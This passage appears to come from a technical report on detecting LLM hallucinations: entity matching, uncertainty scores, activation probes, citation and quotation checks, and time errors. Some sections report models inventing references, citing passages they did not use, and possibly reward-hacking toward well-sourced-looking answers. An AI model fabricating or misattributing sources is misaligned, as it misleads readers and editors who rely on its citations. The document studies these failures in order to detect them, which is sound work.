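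Models also learn to produce unmatched names from such data. When Nan and colleagues removed training examples with unmatched names, about a third of XSUM, the entity precision of their model's summaries rose from 93.6% to 98.2%. They measured both figures on a test set filtered in the same way.

### What string matching achieves alone

The best recent test of plain matching uses RAGTruth, a public collection of nearly 18,000 answers that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama 2 models wrote from supplied material. Human annotators marked the words in each answer that conflict with the material or have no basis in it. The test set has 2,700 answers, split equally among summaries, replies to questions and descriptions of structured records.

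Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, wrote a program that extracts checkable values from each answer, searches the source for exact and then approximate matches, and tests whether related figures add up. It flags the whole answer if too little of it matches. They set the threshold on the training portion and left it unchanged for the test.

| Test answers | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
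|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,700 | 0.415 | 0.842 | 0.640 |
| Descriptions of structured records | 0.654 | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| Summaries | 0.266 | 0.475 | 0.575 |
| Replies to questions | 0.207 | 0.912 | 0.569 |

Since 34.9% of the test answers contained an error, flagging every answer would have given a precision of 0.349. Matching raised that to 0.415. Exact matching alone had an AUROC of 0.627, so the approximate matching and the arithmetic added very little.

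Matching was only modestly able to tell good answers from bad on structured records, with an AUROC of 0.667. Răduță and colleagues call it a strong detector for these records, where its F1 was 0.776, but AUROC is a better guide because much of that F1 score came from how common errors were. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 64% of the answers contained an error, so a program that flagged every answer would have had an F1 of about 0.78.

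LLM judges did much better than string matching on the same 2,700 answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.843, and both are small models by current standards. One reason for the gap is that a match only shows that a string occurs in the source. The Okafor time smear therefore passes, whereas a judge can compare the dates in the sentence with those in the record. Matching can also flag a correct answer because it leaves out part of a name or uses a synonym.

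Averaging the two scores did not help either. AUROC fell to 0.841 with Claude and 0.837 with GPT. Averaging can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose the judge correctly gives a wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a sound one, 0.7 against 0.5. The matching program gives the wrong answer 0.2, because all its names occur in the source, and the sound one 0.6, because it uses short forms. The averages are 0.45 and 0.55, so the sound answer looks more suspicious.

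The combination did slightly raise average precision, a measure that gives more weight to the most suspect answers, from 0.681 to 0.692 with Claude and from 0.694 to 0.705 with GPT. Răduță and colleagues suggest learning the weights from data, or flagging an answer when either score passes its own threshold, but they tested neither method.

All of them work for FlowX.AI, and their paper presents the company's system, HALO. They argue that checks against the source text catch the confident inventions that LLM judges are worst at spotting. They acknowledge that their own test qualifies this argument, since the judge alone did far better than the checks alone, and simply averaging the two scores made the judge's ranking slightly worse. The test used a small reimplementation rather than the company's product. It also counted every kind of error in RAGTruth, including false statements about correctly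 named things, so an AUROC of 0.640 probably understates how well matching finds unbound entities.

### Comparing a name with its context

Jia and colleagues go beyond spelling. For each name in an answer, their method retrieves up to five passages from the supplied text, picks the most relevant and compares it with the name in three ways. Apart from a small bonus for passages that contain key terms from the question, the support for a named entity is:

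support = 0.45 × spelling + 0.45 × meaning + 0.10 × numbers

The spelling score is 1 if the passage contains the name, and otherwise depends on how many words the name and passage share. The meaning score compares numerical representations of the two texts, so a paraphrase can still score well. The last term measures how closely any numbers in the texts agree.

The method then recalculates the support in separate trials, each with one change to the evidence: removing the strongest passage, stripping capitals and punctuation, closing up extra spaces, or deleting symbols. It records the lowest result. A name that matched by accident should lose its support easily. This step contributed more than any other part of the method. Without it, the average AUROC over three datasets fell from 0.876 to 0.820.

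If a short record states a fact only once, though, removing the strongest passage leaves nothing to support it. The Harlow record has a single entry for Okafor, so the name would look fragile even though it is correct. The method may suit a search that returns several overlapping passages better than a company record with no repetition.

The finished system uses these scores to train a language model to copy an answer and put tags around the unsupported names. On RAGTruth, it detected flawed answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, depending on the model, but identified individual unsupported entities with an AUROC of only 0.77 to 0.78. Jia and colleagues give no entity-level scores for other methods, so it is hard to say how good 0.78 is.

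One of their examples shows that a flag can correctly signal a wrong answer but mark the wrong words. The supplied passages give the height of Masherbrum as 7,821 metres and that of Khunyang Chhish as 7,823. The answer gives both heights correctly but names Masherbrum as the taller mountain. The model tags "Masherbrum" and "7821 m". Both are in the passages, and the height is correct, so an editor who trusted the tags might change a correct number. The mistake is in the comparison, which makes it a contradicted fact.

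### Why uncertainty scores over-flag names

Some methods use no supplied facts. They assume that a model is less certain when it invents something, and they measure that uncertainty from the probability the model gives each token. A token with probability *p* scores −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

Names are hard for this approach. After "Harlow Dairy runs a plant at", thousands of towns could follow, so even the correct one has a low probability. The score measures how hard the word was to predict, not whether it is wrong. The problem is worst for rare names because they seldom appear in the training data and may also be split into several unfamiliar fragments.

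*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem with a dataset called HalluEntity. It contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 short units. The paper calls these units entities, even when they are ordinary words such as "is" and "born". GPT-4o labelled the units using existing true-or-false judgements about each biography, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. About 15% of the units were hallucinated.

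They tested five scores. The results below use probabilities from Llama 3 8B, with each score's threshold set where its F1 was highest.

| Score | What it measures | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How improbable each token was | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | How widely the model spread its probabilities | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Improbability after grouping alternatives with the same meaning | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
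| SAR | Improbability, weighted by the token's importance to the sentence | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | Likelihood and entropy for keywords, plus suspicion carried over from earlier words | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Claim-conditioned probability reached perfect recall by flagging everything, so its precision equals the share of errors in the data. Even with Focus, the best of the five, 62% of the flags were false. Focus scores only keywords such as names and nouns, so it rarely flags "is" or "to", but it flags many correct names. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, it highlighted "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", both correct.

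SAR has the opposite problem with some names of more than one word. It measures a word's importance by how much the sentence's meaning changes when the word is deleted. Deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" from "Santa Cruz" changes little, so SAR gives both words a low weight and can miss an invented "Santa Cruz".

When a checker scores a name by its most suspicious token, as Obeso and colleagues did in their tests of token uncertainty, longer names cause more false flags because each extra token is another chance to cross the threshold. If each token of a real name has a 5% chance of crossing it, a one-token name has a 5% chance of a false flag, and a five-token name has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This calculation treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't, so the exact figure will differ.

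Yeh and colleagues repeated the test with 17 models and found that the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. Larger models were rarely much better. But all 17 models were reading biographies written by ChatGPT, so the scores measure how surprising the biographies were to a different model, not how uncertain ChatGPT was when it wrote them.

A checker with evidence can do better on the same biographies, but not every checker does. For SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane added retrieved background material to each biography. GPT-5-mini, using only a prompt, had a word-level F1 of 0.525. LettuceDetect, a detector trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.198, although it had scored 0.833 on RAGTruth's own questions. A trained detector's good results on familiar material are therefore a weak guide to how it will handle names in other records.

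### Reading the model's activations

A model's output probabilities contain only part of the information it computes. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A small classifier, or *probe*, can learn to recognise the activation patterns that accompany invented names. Obeso and colleagues took this approach in September 2025.

To collect many examples of true and invented names, they first asked models thousands of questions that invite detailed answers, on subjects such as medicine, court cases and the lives of well-known people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, citations and similar details in each answer, searched the web for them and labelled each as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted items with either of the last two labels as hallucinated. They discarded any item that did not appear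 word for word in the answer, because Claude occasionally labelled text that the answer didn't contain.

The simplest probe turns the activations *h* of token *i* into a probability:

*p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe takes its input from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and adds almost no computation.

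Training on every token equally would teach the probe the wrong thing. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is false, yet the label covers the whole phrase. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss

The token loss compares every token with its label, while the span loss looks only at the highest-scoring token in each labelled phrase. The span loss therefore needs just one high score in a false phrase but low scores for every token in a sound one, which also discourages false flags on long names. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and from the highest-scoring token in each phrase by the end.

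This simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. The 0.90 mentioned earlier comes from a version that also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers. That version beat semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of ten sampled continuations and had an AUROC of 0.71. Adapters can change how the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues recommend an additional penalty to keep its output close to the original.

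At a threshold that flags 10% of sound entities, the version with adapters caught 72% of the hallucinated ones, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. If 15 of every 100 entities in an answer are wrong, as in HalluEntity, the probe would catch about 11 of them and flag eight or nine of the 85 sound ones, so only about 56% of its flags would be right.

These figures also depend on Claude's labels. In the test with planted errors, which used rephrased Wikipedia passages, Claude missed about one error in five and flagged about one correct entity in six. In a separate check, a person agreed with 84% of Claude's labels on a sample of 50. A probe therefore scores lower when it passes a correct name that Claude mislabelled, and higher when it repeats Claude's mistakes. Obeso and colleagues expect the labels to be less accurate on ordinary model output, because facts from Wikipedia are easier to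 verify.

Evidence that a more complex probe helps is mixed. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and trained it on the same kind of data. AUROC on long answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.902 to 0.953, but recall at a 10% false-flag rate rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%. They also report accuracy figures identical to the AUROC to four decimal places for both probes, which looks like a reporting error. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the difference never exceeded 0.01. That study judged whole answers, not individual names, but its result is a reason to try the linear probe first.

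In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used two probes. One finds where a checkable detail begins and ends, and the other uses the activations from the whole phrase to estimate the chance that it is false. When the second probe flags a detail, the model has to keep, withdraw or correct it. The researchers used further probes to grade these responses and trained Gemma 3 12B on the grades. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. The other 48 depended on the probes continuing to run and the model fixing what they flagged.

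Many false statements contain only real names, so probes for names can miss them, as string matching can. Obeso and colleagues give the example "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy exists, but the election may never have happened. Their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase like this, so the probe can learn to catch some of these errors, though it wasn't designed to.

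### Missing from the facts or missing from the world

String matching tests whether an answer is faithful to the record, while the probes of Obeso and colleagues are meant to test whether it is factually correct. If an answer names a real Brightwater plant that the record omits, matching should flag it and the probes should not.

Company records can produce the opposite result. Obeso and colleagues labelled a name as hallucinated if a web search couldn't confirm it, and the staff of a small cooperative may have no presence on the web. A probe trained on such labels might flag Ines Okafor even though the record lists Okafor as a former chief executive. The researchers did not test this case. Others had already trained probes in 2024 to detect conflicts with supplied text, on tasks such as summarising a document.

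Linking an unmatched name to a knowledge base can help to explain it. The program finds entries with a similar name, then uses the surrounding words to choose between them or to decide that none fits. Both steps can fail, since there may be several places called Brightwater, and a search for Paul Reyes may return a different Paul Reyes. Even a correct link to the town of Brightwater doesn't show that Harlow has a plant there.

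| The Brightwater plant | In the supplied facts? | Likely result of an outside search |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and a public register lists it | No | Found |
| Exists, but no public source mentions it | No | Not found |
| Does not exist | No | Not found |

A faithfulness test should flag all three cases as unbound entities. An outside search can identify the plant on the register, but it can't distinguish an obscure plant from an invented one, so the flag should read "not in the supplied facts" rather than "does not exist". If a search finds the name elsewhere, the checker can attach the result as a note, and an editor can decide whether to add the source or remove the name.

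For most uses, it makes sense to match names against the record first, which takes almost no compute, and then send the unmatched ones to an LLM judge with the full record. The judge can recognise short forms that the alias table lacks. It should also check the sentences in which every name matched, because a correct name can still be attached to the wrong fact.

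## Detecting claims credited to the wrong source

A name check can show that a source is in the record, but not that the source supports the claim credited to it. In the Harlow answer, the record contains the fall in milk volume but does not attribute it to the agriculture ministry. A checker that tests only the figure will pass the sentence. A checker that gives the whole sentence a single verdict may lead an editor to delete a correct figure.

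### Four questions about one citation

Even a short credit like this raises four separate questions.

| Question | How to answer it | The ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up outside the supplied facts | Probably, since most countries have one |
| Did the model receive it? | Search the list of supplied sources | No |
| Does it support the claim? | Compare the claim with the source's text | Unknown, because there is no text to compare |
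| Did the model take the claim from it? | Change the source and see whether the answer changes | Almost certainly not, since the figure is in the annual report |

A claim gets an unsupported-attribution flag if the model didn't receive the cited source or if the source doesn't support the claim. Knowing whether the source exists helps an editor decide what to do next. Claims credited to an invented journal article and to a real one that the model never received both get the flag, but the editor can obtain the real article and check the claim against it.

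Some tools check separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on an AI system for small research groups, describes one such tool, called CiteTracer. Broader studies often combine the two problems. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries judge 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini gave to news questions in mid-2025. EBU and BBC (2025) found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, from 15% for Copilot and Perplexity to 72% for Gemini. The 31% is not a rate of unsupported attributions alone, because it includes answers with no sources and credits that nobody could verify, as well as claims that the cited page does not support.

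### Checking who said what

The usual test for a credit comes from a standard that Rashkin and colleagues proposed in 2021, called *attributable to identified sources*, or AIS. The "According to P" question is its informal version. In the formal one, *s* is a sentence, *t* is the time at which someone reads or hears it, and *P* is a set of passages from a larger collection:

A statement *s*, with the meaning it has at time *t*, is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "according to *P*, *s*".

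The listener may reason from the passages. If *P* gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three *Lord of the Rings* films, a sentence that gives the trilogy's total running time as 558 minutes can pass. But the listener has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and Rashkin and colleagues list this as a case that may be hard to judge. The level of confidence is also a choice, so a bank could set it higher than a news site. Like other tests of faithfulness, the standard does not test whether *P* is right.

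*P* can be as small as one sentence, and this matters when a document quotes several people. Suppose the Harlow record also includes a newspaper article with two statements:

- Paul Reyes said that Harlow would keep all its plants open.
- Marta Lind, an official of the dairy workers' union, said that the job cuts had gone too far.

The model then writes, "Reyes admitted that the job cuts had gone too far." If *P* is the whole article, the content passes because Lind's statement supports it. For a claim of the form "X said Y", *P* should contain only X's words:

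1. Split the sentence into the speaker ("Reyes"), the reporting verb ("admitted") and the content ("the job cuts had gone too far").
2. Find the speaker in the record. The alias column links "Reyes" to Paul Reyes.
3. Collect every statement that the record credits to Reyes. Here there is one, about the plants.
4. Test the content against that statement alone. It doesn't mention the job cuts, so the check raises a flag.
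5. If the content passes, compare the verbs. "Said" and "told reporters" are interchangeable, but "admitted" suggests reluctance and "denied" reverses the meaning.

In an example from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". Yulia Svyrydenko, then a minister, had said it, and the article ChatGPT cited attributed the quote to her.

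For the splitting step, *FactAppeal* (2025) provides a scheme for labelling news articles that marks the claim, the source, the source's title or credentials, and whether the quotation is direct or indirect. Identifying the speaker is harder when the text uses "the minister" or a pronoun instead of a name. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026) found that programs identify speakers more accurately when they first link names and pronouns that refer to the same person. That result comes from fiction, where long stretches of dialogue often leave the speaker unnamed, so the gain may differ in news or company records.

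The speaker match can also be too strict. Reyes runs Harlow, so "Harlow said it would keep its plants open" is normal usage, and a checker that requires the personal name would flag it wrongly. A news outlet, however, does not speak for the people it quotes. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF's news service with an analysis linking climate change to a higher risk of forest fires around Los Angeles, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. To tell these cases apart, the fact record needs separate columns for the speaker and the document, and a note of whom each speaker represents.

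### What ordinary software can settle

Some parts of this work have exact answers that a program can find without a language model, such as whether a quotation appears in a document. But each of these checks can accept a wrong attribution or flag a correct one, and they fail in different ways.

| Check | What the program does | Wrong credit it can pass | Right credit it can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
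| Reference | Looks up the title and identifier | A real paper that doesn't support the claim | A paper that the databases lack |
| Link | Requests the page | A working page on another subject | A page that blocks automated requests |
| Quotation | Searches for the exact words | The right words from the wrong speaker | A correct translation |
| Date | Compares it with the source's date | A correct date beside a false claim | An article whose print and online dates differ |

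Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to check model-generated references in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. Their program searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and kept any result with a similarity of at least 0.90. A person then removed different papers with nearly identical titles. The program also tested whether the PubMed number or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) led to the same paper, because a working identifier can belong to a different one. For example, one model gave the correct title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

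A missing or mismatched identifier is also weak evidence that a reference was invented. Of the 24,518 responses in the study, 13,580 gave a title that searches could not find, and another 2,948 named a real paper but gave no identifier that led to it. A checker that labeled every reference in these two groups as invented would be wrong for 18% of them.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a program that checks links. If a page does not load, the program searches for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If it finds one, the link probably led to a real page that has since disappeared. Otherwise, the link probably never worked, although the archive does not save every page.

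They turned this into a tool called urlhealth and let three models use it while answering questions. The share of links that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, because of things like paywalls and blocks on automated requests. When the researchers opened 600 of these unclassified links in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked but accessible, so most flags in this group would be false if a checker flagged every link it couldn't open.

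Quotations need the strictest check, because readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact. A paraphrase that would be harmless elsewhere in an answer is an error there. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as describing a "stupid trade war", but Trudeau's words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, which may explain the mistake. In a BBC test that Nieman Lab reported in February 2025, 13% of the quotations that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. Before searching a source for a quotation, a program should standardise spaces and the style of quotation marks, so that it flags only changes in wording.

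The main argument for using ordinary software for these checks is that its results are repeatable and easy to trace. If a program rejects a quotation, an editor can see which words it failed to find. An LLM judge may give a different verdict on another run, and its access to evidence can change. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a judge that searched the web to decide whether citations existed. During the study, the judge's searches became less reliable, and it began to count some real works as fabricated. Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper limits.

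Once a program has removed broken references and retrieved the cited passage, the judge only has to decide whether the passage supports the claim. But passing the software checks is weak evidence that a source is reliable. One developer tested rules that scored citations by age, web domain and suspicious wording. In a simulated run with about 52 fabricated citations and 48 genuine ones, the rules rejected 19 of the fabricated citations and none of the genuine ones, so about 33 fabrications passed. The test was artificial, and the rules did not include a lookup in a registry of publications, which would probably have caught more.

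A person also needs to review failed lookups. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, treated a missing database match only as a sign that a reference may have been invented, because gaps in the databases, unusual formatting and badly extracted titles can also prevent a match. The study called a reference hallucinated only after repeated manual searches had failed and some of its details were found to be verifiably false. This review can take a lot of work even when flags are rare. According to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), the company GPTZero flagged 9,000 of 700,000 citations (1.3%) in submissions to one machine-learning conference for further checking.

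### How often models invent references

Recent models that cannot search the web still often invent references. Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it. In 55.4% of responses the reference was fabricated, meaning that a search found no paper with that title. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

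Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. This was worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined and fabricated 13.0% of its responses. A low fabrication rate can therefore reflect frequent declining as well as knowledge.

Many references to real papers were also wrong in their details:

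| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct, among those | Every field correct, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Most of the wrong author lists had the right first author followed by invented co-authors. A check that compared only the title and first author would miss these errors. Because the cited paper exists, the check should flag the author list as wrong rather than the reference as invented. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also distinguishes invented references from real ones with corrupted details.

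Models that can search the web invent fewer sources, but they still invent some. Rao and colleagues checked links from ten models and research agents that could search. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's links were dead and had no archived copy. The combined rate was 10.7% for the two agents that write long research reports and 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. Most of the difference came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. All ten systems are now old. Also, a working link shows only that the page exists.

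The wording of a request also affects how much models invent. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open-weight models, with and without a request for citations. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others had been further trained to follow instructions. Asking for citations sharply increased invention in the instruction-trained models. Across 15 models, the effect was 41.5 percentage points higher for instruction-trained models than for base models. Asking for an answer of similar length without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

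Naboulsi suspected that training rewards answers for looking well sourced, but concluded that the increase in invented references could also come from models simply following the user's request. Either way, a checker should expect more invented references when the user has demanded sources.

Publication dates can also help detect invented citations. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of model-generated citations that were invented rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. Flagging recent citations would catch many inventions, but it could also produce many false flags because recent papers are the most likely to be missing from a database.

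Invented references have also reached published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. *MuninAI* cites an audit that estimates about 146,000 hallucinated citations in 2025 preprints and journal articles. A search engine can return a paper that cites a nonexistent work, so a checker shouldn't treat the citation as proof that the work exists.

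### Whether the source supports the claim

A checker that has the source's text still has to compare the claim with it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested language models on this task with a legal dataset called PARCEL. American lawyers often follow a citation with a short explanation in brackets, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". The models had to decide whether a court decision supported such a statement, contradicted it or left it open.

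Demir and Canbaz had a language model write supported statements about 85 decisions by New York's highest court, using examples from real legal briefs as a guide. The model then altered these statements to create false ones. Some contradicted the decision by crediting the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge or reversing the outcome. Others added a detail or an earlier case that was absent from the decision. Of the 3,396 statements in the finished set, about half contradict the decision, about a quarter are supported by it, and about a quarter include something absent from it.

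Seven models read each decision in full. Six reached an accuracy of 90% or more, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 97%. Demir and Canbaz had also used that model to extract the example statements from the briefs, which may have given it an advantage. Across all seven models, the verdicts were:

| Correct label | Model answered "supported" | Model answered "contradicted" | Model answered "absent" |
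|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Contradicted | 4.3% | 94.3% | 1.4% |
| Absent | 15.4% | 5.4% | 79.2% |

The models accepted claims as supported more than three times as often when the decision didn't contain them as when it contradicted them. A model can detect a contradiction by finding the conflicting passage, but it has to read the whole decision to establish that a claim is absent. Models can also easily accept plausible legal statements based on general knowledge.

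These models flagged only 2.2% of supported statements. But if 50 of every 1,000 claims were absent and the other 950 supported, the models would flag about 42 of the absent claims and 21 of the supported ones, so only two thirds of their flags would be correct.

Average accuracy was lowest, at 86%, on contradicted claims that credited the majority's ruling to a dissenter or a dissenter's view to the majority. The words in these claims appear in the decision but come from a different judge's opinion, so the speaker-and-content check should help if the record marks where each opinion begins.

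Demir and Canbaz report an average accuracy of 72% on statements that introduced an earlier case the decision never mentioned, though the seven scores they list average 74%. Llama 3.3 70B got 24% of these statements right, while Gemini 3 Flash got 95%. A text search could catch many of them, because a decision that never names a case can't have relied on it by name. The search would have to recognize short forms of case names to avoid false flags.

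Some of the hardest claims in PARCEL are arguably correct paraphrases. One statement describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law, which covers that offence. Demir and Canbaz label the statement absent because the decision does not contain the description. They count a verdict of "supported" as an error caused by outside knowledge. A lawyer would probably accept the paraphrase. Under the AIS test, the verdict depends on whether the listener knows the statute. A legal checker therefore needs either the text of the law in its record or an explicit rule about what readers should know.

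### Opinions that lose their speaker

A model can also leave out a needed attribution. If it writes "The job cuts at Harlow went too far", it presents Marta Lind's opinion as a fact. The supplied facts show only that Lind said this, not that it is true. A check that looks only for phrases like "according to" would skip this sentence.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this error in a test of newsroom tools. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over a US ban on TikTok, including 150 news articles and 145 legal documents. They put five questions, ranging from broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites the documents a user uploads. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT could not take 300 documents. One researcher checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

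Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The tools often made unsupported remarks about a document's purpose or audience, or turned somebody's opinion into a general statement. For example, a senator's view at a hearing was presented as an undisputed fact about the dangers of TikTok. In other cases, the tools wrote that something "is seen as" true without saying who saw it that way. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers.

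The study covered only 40 answers on one subject, labelled by one annotator, so it is better evidence that the error occurs than of how often it occurs. The tools also date from the summer of 2025. But journalists in the EBU and BBC study independently found similar cases. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, when its source was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. It also repeated, without attribution, the White House's account of how the United States had set its tariffs, which several economists had disputed.

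Finding a dropped credit means starting from the source:

1. Take a claim that the answer makes without a credit and find the passage that supports it.
2. See whether the passage presents the claim as somebody's statement or opinion.
3. Look for other supplied facts that establish the claim independently.
4. If there are none, flag the missing credit and show the editor who made the statement.

A checker that flagged every dropped credit would annoy its users. "Milk volume fell 8% in 2025" is normally fine without a mention of Harlow's annual report, the source of the figure, because the cooperative measures its own milk. Limiting the flag to opinions, predictions, explanations of causes and disputed claims would help, but this is difficult. In the tariff example, the White House's account reads like a plain description of policy, and a checker would need other sources to detect that economists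 dispute it. Neither Hagar and colleagues nor the EBU and BBC tested an automatic check, so their studies give no false-flag rate for this error.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

A credit can pass all the checks so far and still misstate where the answer came from. A model may produce Harlow's date, 1987, from its training and then cite a supplied passage that happens to agree. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often this happens by changing the passages.

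In the Harlow example, the researchers would change 1987 to another year, such as 2011, in every supplied passage and title, then ask the question again. The model used the passages if it answers 2011 and its memory if it still answers 1987. The researchers discard the case if it gives neither date. They ran this test on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model and on Llama 3.1 8B, with 800 questions per model and five retrieved passages per question.

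Among the claims that could be classified, the share that came from memory rose with size in the Qwen models, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, and was highest in Llama, at 15.7%. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation did not indicate where a claim came from.

The measured rate of answering from memory depends on the test. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may read the passage but reject an absurd date, and the method counts this as answering from memory. An early version of the test also left the titles unchanged, so a model could read "2016 Summer Olympics" above a passage that gave 2029. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

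Abbas and colleagues then tested whether existing checks could identify which claims came from memory. An entailment model did no better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.51. They attribute this to the model choosing a citation that agrees with its answer when it answers from memory. That explanation is convincing for ordinary use, because a check for support cannot show whether a date came from the cited source or from memory if both give the same date.

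It does not fit their experiment as well. They had removed the original date from every passage, so a claim from memory conflicted with the passage it cited. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 35 claims from memory had their value in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model failed partly because it did not detect a changed date, a serious weakness in any checker.

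The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. If the passages hardly change the prediction, the model probably knew the value already. These signals had an average AUROC of 0.79, but they don't show whether the model used what it knew. The same Qwen model could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of them.

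Whether such a signal is good enough to act on depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a false flag costs 1 and a miss costs *c*. A flag with precision *p* saves *pc* on average and costs 1 − *p*, so flagging is worthwhile only if

*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If a missed error and a false flag are equally bad, flagging helps only when precision exceeds 0.5, and the highest precision that Abbas and colleagues reached was 0.45. If a miss is five times as bad as a false flag, the threshold falls to about 0.17. With that weighting, flagging 35% of the claims from the largest Qwen model cut the weighted total of errors by 46%. The researchers still consider the detector too inaccurate for use, and few editors would want to review a third of all claims.

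For most answers, an editor doesn't need to know whether the model took a claim from the supplied source or from memory. If the source supports the claim, a reader who follows the citation will find the evidence. The claim's origin matters more when the source changes. If Harlow corrects its founding date from 1987 to 1978, a model that answers from memory may keep giving 1987 and citing the corrected record. Searching that record for "1987" would then expose the error.

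## Detecting statements that mix up dates and periods

The sentence "Under Ines Okafor its 365 staff handled nearly a tenth less milk in 2025" would still mix up times (a time smear) even if it cited the annual report for the fall in milk volume. To catch this, a checker has to work out when each supplied fact was true and what time the sentence claims for it.

### Five errors

Suppose the model writes its answer on 1 March 2026, the date of the record, and that Harlow published its 2025 annual report in February 2026. The answer could then get a time wrong in five ways.

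| Error | Example | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date for an event | "Founded in 1978" | Founded in 1987 |
| Facts from two periods joined | "Under Ines Okafor its 365 staff" | Okafor left in June 2024; the headcount is from the end of 2025 |
| Past state given as current | "Ines Okafor runs Harlow" | Paul Reyes has run it since June 2024 |
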